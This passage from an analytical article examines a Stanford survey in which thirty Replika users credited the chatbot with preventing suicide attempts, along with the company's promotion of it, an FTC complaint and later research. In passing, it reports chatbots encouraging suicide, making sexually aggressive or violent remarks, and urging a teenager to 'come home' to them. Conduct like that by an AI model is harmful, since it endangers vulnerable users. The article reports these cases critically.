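For this reason, it is hard to accept Elbarbary and colleagues' suggestion that 3% may be an upper bound for commercial chatbots without clinical validation. A count of unprompted remarks cannot set an upper bound, and it cannot set a lower one either, because some of the thirty might have survived without Replika. Elbarbary and colleagues also rate the survey as a high concern for bias, which is fair.

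The missing comparison group matters most here. Many people who consider suicide never attempt it, and a crisis may pass because a friend calls, someone at a hotline helps or the person gets through the night. To estimate Replika's effect, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who did not have it. They would also need to know how many participants had been suicidal, which the article does not report. The 30 who credited Replika with stopping an attempt would be half of 60 suicidal participants but only a tenth of 300.

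Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used comparison groups in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, though they measured a different outcome. They studied the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users for a year before and a year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these users with people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. After joining the forums, Replika users showed greater increases in suicidal language and in language about loneliness than all three groups.

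The study is a good reason not to assume that Replika reduces suicidal thinking overall, but it does not show that the thirty students were wrong. A program classified the posts, and writing about suicide is not the same as attempting it. People may write about such thoughts because they have become more willing to seek help. Matching also cannot remove the effect of a breakup or bereavement that leads someone both to Replika and to despair. The posts date from 2023 to 2025, and the app had changed since the students used it.

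Yuan and colleagues consider it neither practical nor ethical to assign people to an AI companion at random. The ethical difficulty is serious for suicidal people, but less so in studies of loneliness and friendship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used random assignment to test the social effects of a companion chatbot over three weeks.

The paper also describes the suicide finding inconsistently. According to the abstract, 3% of participants reported that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", but in the results the same thirty people reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. A person can decide against an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts, so these reports are better evidence that some users believed Replika had got them through a crisis than that it had ended their suicidal thoughts.

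### The authors' cautions and the funding correction

Maples and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They warn of selection bias in the responses and write that others must study the positive findings further before drawing conclusions about whether AI companions work. They call for close scrutiny of "many unexplored risks" and mention accusations that chatbots have encouraged suicidal thoughts, including one involving a Belgian man who died after conversations with a chatbot.

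Maples and her co-authors make stronger claims elsewhere. They ask how Replika became "a life-saving mechanism" for these students, which assumes that it did. They also suggest that more students might use mental health services if an AI companion delivered them. In support, they note that 43% of the group of thirty engaged with Replika on these topics, while only 20% of students in general sought counselling and 4% sought psychiatric care. But the thirty are in the group because they wrote about suicide, so it would be fairer to compare them with other suicidal students, who presumably seek help more often than students in general.

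The original article also left out its acknowledgements. On 15 February 2024, *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) added the missing section, in which the researchers thank the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for a seed grant. Maples held a graduate fellowship at the same institute. The correction does not change the study's results.

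## How the study has been used and disputed since 2024

### Maples's public statements

Maples has made stronger claims for AI companions in interviews than in the paper she co-wrote. In March 2025 Eagleman asked her about a teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. She said The New York Times had interviewed her about the case because her work "has proven that AI companions can halt suicidal ideation". She called Replika a "last line of defense" for students who felt alone at four in the morning, because it was in their pocket and did not judge them.

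The claim that Replika "can" halt suicidal thoughts would be true if it had done so for one person. Thirty students wrote that Replika had kept them from attempting suicide, but without a comparison group, the survey can establish only that they believed this.

Maples also told Eagleman that the paper had appeared in "Nature", but it appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a specialist journal from the same publisher. Human Progress' *can an ai friend make you less lonely*, an extract from a Guardian article, also places the study in "the journal Nature". Because Nature is among the most prestigious journals in science, the error may lead people to trust the result more.

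Maples offered the survey as "counter evidence" to fears raised by the teenager's death, although its participants were adults who used a different app. As far as she knew, the chatbot had not told him to act. The complaint, as she understood it, was that the chatbot had not said "no" firmly enough and that his mother had not known about the relationship. His mother later gave a more serious account in her US Senate testimony, which appears on The Luddite. She said the chatbot had never told him to talk to a human and had urged him to "come home" to it.

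Maples was more careful when Eagleman asked whether anyone in the study had come closer to suicide because of Replika. She said she had seen no such case, but that reporting would be imperfect and her team had no information about people who had left the app. So even if all thirty were right, the survey could not show whether Replika does suicidal users more good than harm.

She also said that an AI companion that discusses suicide needs safeguards, so that users know to go to a human expert. She argued for allowing such conversations because people will use the companion. Woebot, a chatbot designed as a therapist, has the right responses and controls, she said, but "abysmally low usage", and a depressed person is more likely to turn to a best friend than to a therapist. This is a fair argument, since a treatment cannot help people who don't use it. However, Elbarbary and colleagues cite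 a randomised trial in which Woebot moderately reduced symptoms of depression within two weeks. The survey provides no comparable estimate for Replika, so we cannot use it to judge whether a larger audience makes up for the lack of clinical design.

Maples saw no evidence that AI companions were "truly displacing deep human connection at scale". She believes that people's brains will never respond to software exactly as they do to someone in the room. She recalled one participant who had been suicidal and had nobody to turn to. The woman bonded with Replika, became less depressed, made friends and then no longer wanted the app.

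Maples also has reservations about the products. She thinks AI companions that push back would be better for society than ones that agree with everything. Some participants told her that they took out abusive impulses on Replika instead of on people, and she considers it an open question whether this protects anyone or makes abuse seem normal. She doesn't use an AI companion herself, partly because the company would own her data.

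### Luka's promotion and the reports of harm

Luka promoted the study as soon as it appeared. 404 Media reported in May 2024 that someone who seemed to represent Replika had announced the app's "first Stanford study" on Reddit and said it showed how Replika could help people live happier lives. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, discussed the findings on podcasts and emphasised the result on suicide. In January 2024 she also announced Tomo, an AI mental health coach.

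Her interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast opens with a clip of the host talking about reducing suicides "by something like 25% or more". The survey cannot support any such figure, because the researchers did not count suicides or follow anyone over time. Alejandro Ruiz and Julia Zimmerman, who write The Luddite, say the word "student" never comes up in the interview.

Luka also cited the study in the app. Ruiz and Zimmerman found that one of the first screens a new user sees attributes this sentence to Stanford University: "Stimulation of other human relationships, not displacement, was reported in association with Replika use". Maples and her co-authors had written only that participants were more likely to report stimulation than displacement, and about 80 participants did report displacement. Luka is therefore telling new users that displacement was not reported, just as they are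 deciding how much to rely on the app.

Replika had also changed between the students' survey in late 2021 and Luka's advertising in 2024. In 2023, according to 404 Media, users complained that their AI companions had become sexually aggressive. Luka then blocked erotic role-play, abruptly ending romantic relationships that some users had kept up for years. Many said this pushed them into a crisis, and the moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted suicide prevention hotlines. Luka soon restored the feature for some users.

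404 Media also found screenshots on Reddit in which Replika encouraged suicide or mistook an unrelated message for a threat of self-harm. One user said the app had helped with depression until it said it had dreamed of raping them. Another, a married man, credited it with helping him through depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and panic. Scientific American describes research that found similarly mixed accounts in users' posts. Many people praised Replika's support, but when one user asked whether it would be good to kill themselves, it answered "it would, yes". According to a 2023 safety page, the company had since tuned its models to respond more safely.

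These accounts have the same weakness as the thirty favourable ones, because people chose to post them and nobody knows how many users had no such experience. They still show that Replika has failed people in the situation for which Luka was promoting it. One Reddit user replied to the study's announcement by saying that the app may have been helpful in 2021, but later changes had made it the opposite.

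### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint about Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces rules against deceptive advertising. Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that the groups accused the company of misrepresenting research, making health claims without evidence and using testimonials from people who did not exist. They also objected to the app's design, such as its practice of sending a blurred "romantic" picture and offering the premium version to users who tapped on it. The company did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

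In a passage quoted by The Luddite, the 66-page complaint describes Luka's use of the study as "de-contextualized, cherry-picked, and without crucial disclaimers". The accusation is against the company, not Maples. Comparing the opening screen with the paper supports at least the charge of misrepresentation.

Chow doubted that the commission would act. Its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had generally favoured deregulation and argued in 2024 that regulators should not sort people's emotional responses into permitted and prohibited ones. Ruiz and Zimmerman discussed the complaint in May 2026 without mentioning a decision, and it is unclear whether the commission opened an investigation.

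### The exchange in npj Mental Health Research

Ruiz and Zimmerman criticised the study on their blog, then wrote to the journal in early 2024. In November 2025 the journal published their letter as a Matters Arising, its format for criticism of papers it has published, with a reply from Maples and her co-authors. Zimmerman was a postdoctoral researcher and Ruiz a graduate research assistant at the University of Vermont, according to *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a page from Zimmerman's research group, SOCKS. Ruiz and Zimmerman answered the reply on their blog in May 2026.

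Ruiz and Zimmerman argue that many people come to Replika for romance or sex, and that the study should have said so. Replika's users may therefore differ from those of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a reader unfamiliar with Replika would not know this.

Maples and her co-authors reply that they deliberately limited their study to peer-reviewed research and their own data, and did not analyse marketing. They add that advertisements published after the survey are not evidence of who took part in it, and they describe their sample as balanced between men and women. They call the comparison anachronistic because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021.

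They are right about the timing of some of the marketing, since the advertisements for "spicy selfies" that 404 Media described were running in 2023. The rest of the reply is less convincing. Ruiz and Zimmerman mentioned ChatGPT to show how people who read the paper now might misunderstand it, so its release date is irrelevant. Gender balance is also a separate question, because a sample can include many women and still consist largely of people who use the app for romance.

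Maples had told Eagleman that men report sexual conversations with Replika more often, but that women have similarly erotic or romantic relationships with it. She was arguing against the idea that the app appeals only to isolated men, but her point also supports the critics on the most important fact in this dispute. The researchers have the participants' open answers and could count how many mention romance or sex, but their reply doesn't include that count.

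The effect on the suicide result is harder to judge. A user who is in love with Replika may be more likely to listen to it in a crisis, or more likely to give it credit afterwards. Either way, the result might not apply to chatbots that people use for other purposes, although the paper's title refers to "GPT3-enabled chatbots" in general.

Ruiz and Zimmerman read too much into a study in which only one Replika user had started using the app to vent without being judged. They say this contradicts Maples's picture of students alone at four in the morning. But people can download an app for one reason and later use it for another, as Maples's interviews for the "mirrors" chapter had shown. Some users do start because they are struggling. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they had come to the app because they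 were lonely, and five wanted help with problems such as anxiety or depression.

The letter accuses the researchers of accepting "the company line" on who uses Replika, why, and what it is for. Zimmerman sees this as part of a wider problem in AI research, where companies increasingly fund projects, supply data and models, and co-author papers. Company claims that scientists fail to question then pass through peer review and the press and end up as marketing.

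Maples and her co-authors reply that they communicated with Replika only to get information their ethics board needed about the app's mental health programming. This is hard to reconcile with their recruitment of participants from a list of Replika users. Luka must have either sent the invitations or given the researchers the addresses, and the invitation that a user posted on Reddit came from Replika.

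Such help is not improper, and surveying an app's users would be hard without it. But it affects who hears about a study and how the study is presented to them. For instance, the Reddit invitation promised "an amazing study". Ruiz and Zimmerman postponed their own answer on this point to a second article. For now, this is the least satisfactory part of the reply, because the researchers could easily clear it up by describing who sent what to whom.

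The critics say Maples should have declared her company, Atypical AI, as a competing interest. They quote the journal's policy that authors should declare financial interests that could embarrass them if revealed after publication. They also mention that Shivon Zilis, a member of Atypical AI's board, used to sit on the board of OpenAI, whose GPT-3 is named in the paper's title.

The researchers respond that Maples founded an "educational assessment company" in 2023 and that it has no financial or intellectual property connection to the research. They argue that if using machine learning counted as a conflict of interest, nearly all modern technology research would have one.

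Atypical AI was founded after the researchers collected their data in 2021, which is a good answer to any suggestion that the company influenced the data collection. But it was ten months old when the paper came out in January 2024, so the founding date doesn't settle whether Maples should have declared it then. The critics argue that Maples runs a company that develops AI for students and published a paper reporting that AI had helped students. They don't object to machine learning itself. They also point out that "educational assessment" omits personalised tutoring, which Maples had included when she described the company for a podcast.

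On balance, Maples should have declared her role at Atypical AI in the study. The connection is indirect, since Atypical AI does not make AI companions, and there is no evidence that it affected the results. But a declaration takes one sentence and lets readers judge. According to Ruiz and Zimmerman, she did declare the role in the reply. The argument about Zilis is much weaker, because her former seat on OpenAI's board gives Atypical AI no obvious stake in a study of Replika.

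Ruiz says he asked Maples for the study's data in February 2024 and never heard back, although the paper lists them as available on request. Answers about suicide are sensitive, so the researchers may have good reasons not to release the full text. A table showing which codes they gave each anonymous participant would carry less risk and would let others check the comparisons between the group of thirty and the other participants.

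### Later evidence on AI companions

The Stanford study of Character.AI users avoids some of these problems. Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao recruited 1,131 users through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, so they did not depend on the company for invitations. 244 participants also donated complete transcripts of their chats, so the researchers did not have to rely only on recollections. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the results, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The institute helped fund both this study and the Replika survey.

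Just under 12% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI. But about half described their chatbot as a friend, partner or companion of some kind, and participants were mainly looking for emotional or social support in over 80% of the chats they donated. This is another reason not to infer too much from why people say they use an app.

Heavy use seemed at first to go with higher well-being, but the pattern depended on who was using the chatbots and why. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavy use went with lower well-being, most strongly when they used the chatbots for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better.

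Zhang and Zhao suspect that chatbots respond badly to emotional conversations and that companies design them to keep people talking, though unhappy people may simply have more to confide. Their study measured the general well-being of people using a different app, so it doesn't contradict what the thirty Replika users reported. But it weakens the assumption that lonely people, who made up 90% of Maples's sample, benefit from AI companions on average.

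*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Maples's participants described almost no harm of this kind. They were adults using one app in 2021, which may explain part of the difference. The questions may also have mattered, because the adolescents took part in a survey about the risks and harms of chatbots, while Maples's participants answered open questions about what had come from using Replika. Many people who have experienced a harm or benefit will not mention it unless researchers ask about it directly, so the two surveys' percentages can't be compared to find out whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they encourage.

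Other researchers continue to cite the 3% figure, not always accurately. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* is fairly careful. It reports the thirty accounts as unprompted answers and suggests that AI companions may be a "lifeline" for students in acute distress, which calls for careful study. Elbarbary and colleagues are less precise. Their abstract describes the participants as "social chatbot users" without mentioning that they were students using a single app. In the results, they write that Replika "halted active suicidal ideation", and in the discussion they refer to a "3% direct benefit".

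The loose wording of the original abstract is partly to blame, but the reviewers added "active" and "direct benefit" themselves. These additions are odd because the reviewers also judged that the survey raises high concern for bias.

The same review cites better evidence on what to expect from digital products. A meta-analysis of 19 randomised trials found that mental health apps used without a therapist modestly reduced depression but had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Those apps were not AI companions, and an average result doesn't rule out that an app helped a few people a great deal. Still, the apps were built to improve mental health, unlike Replika in 2021.
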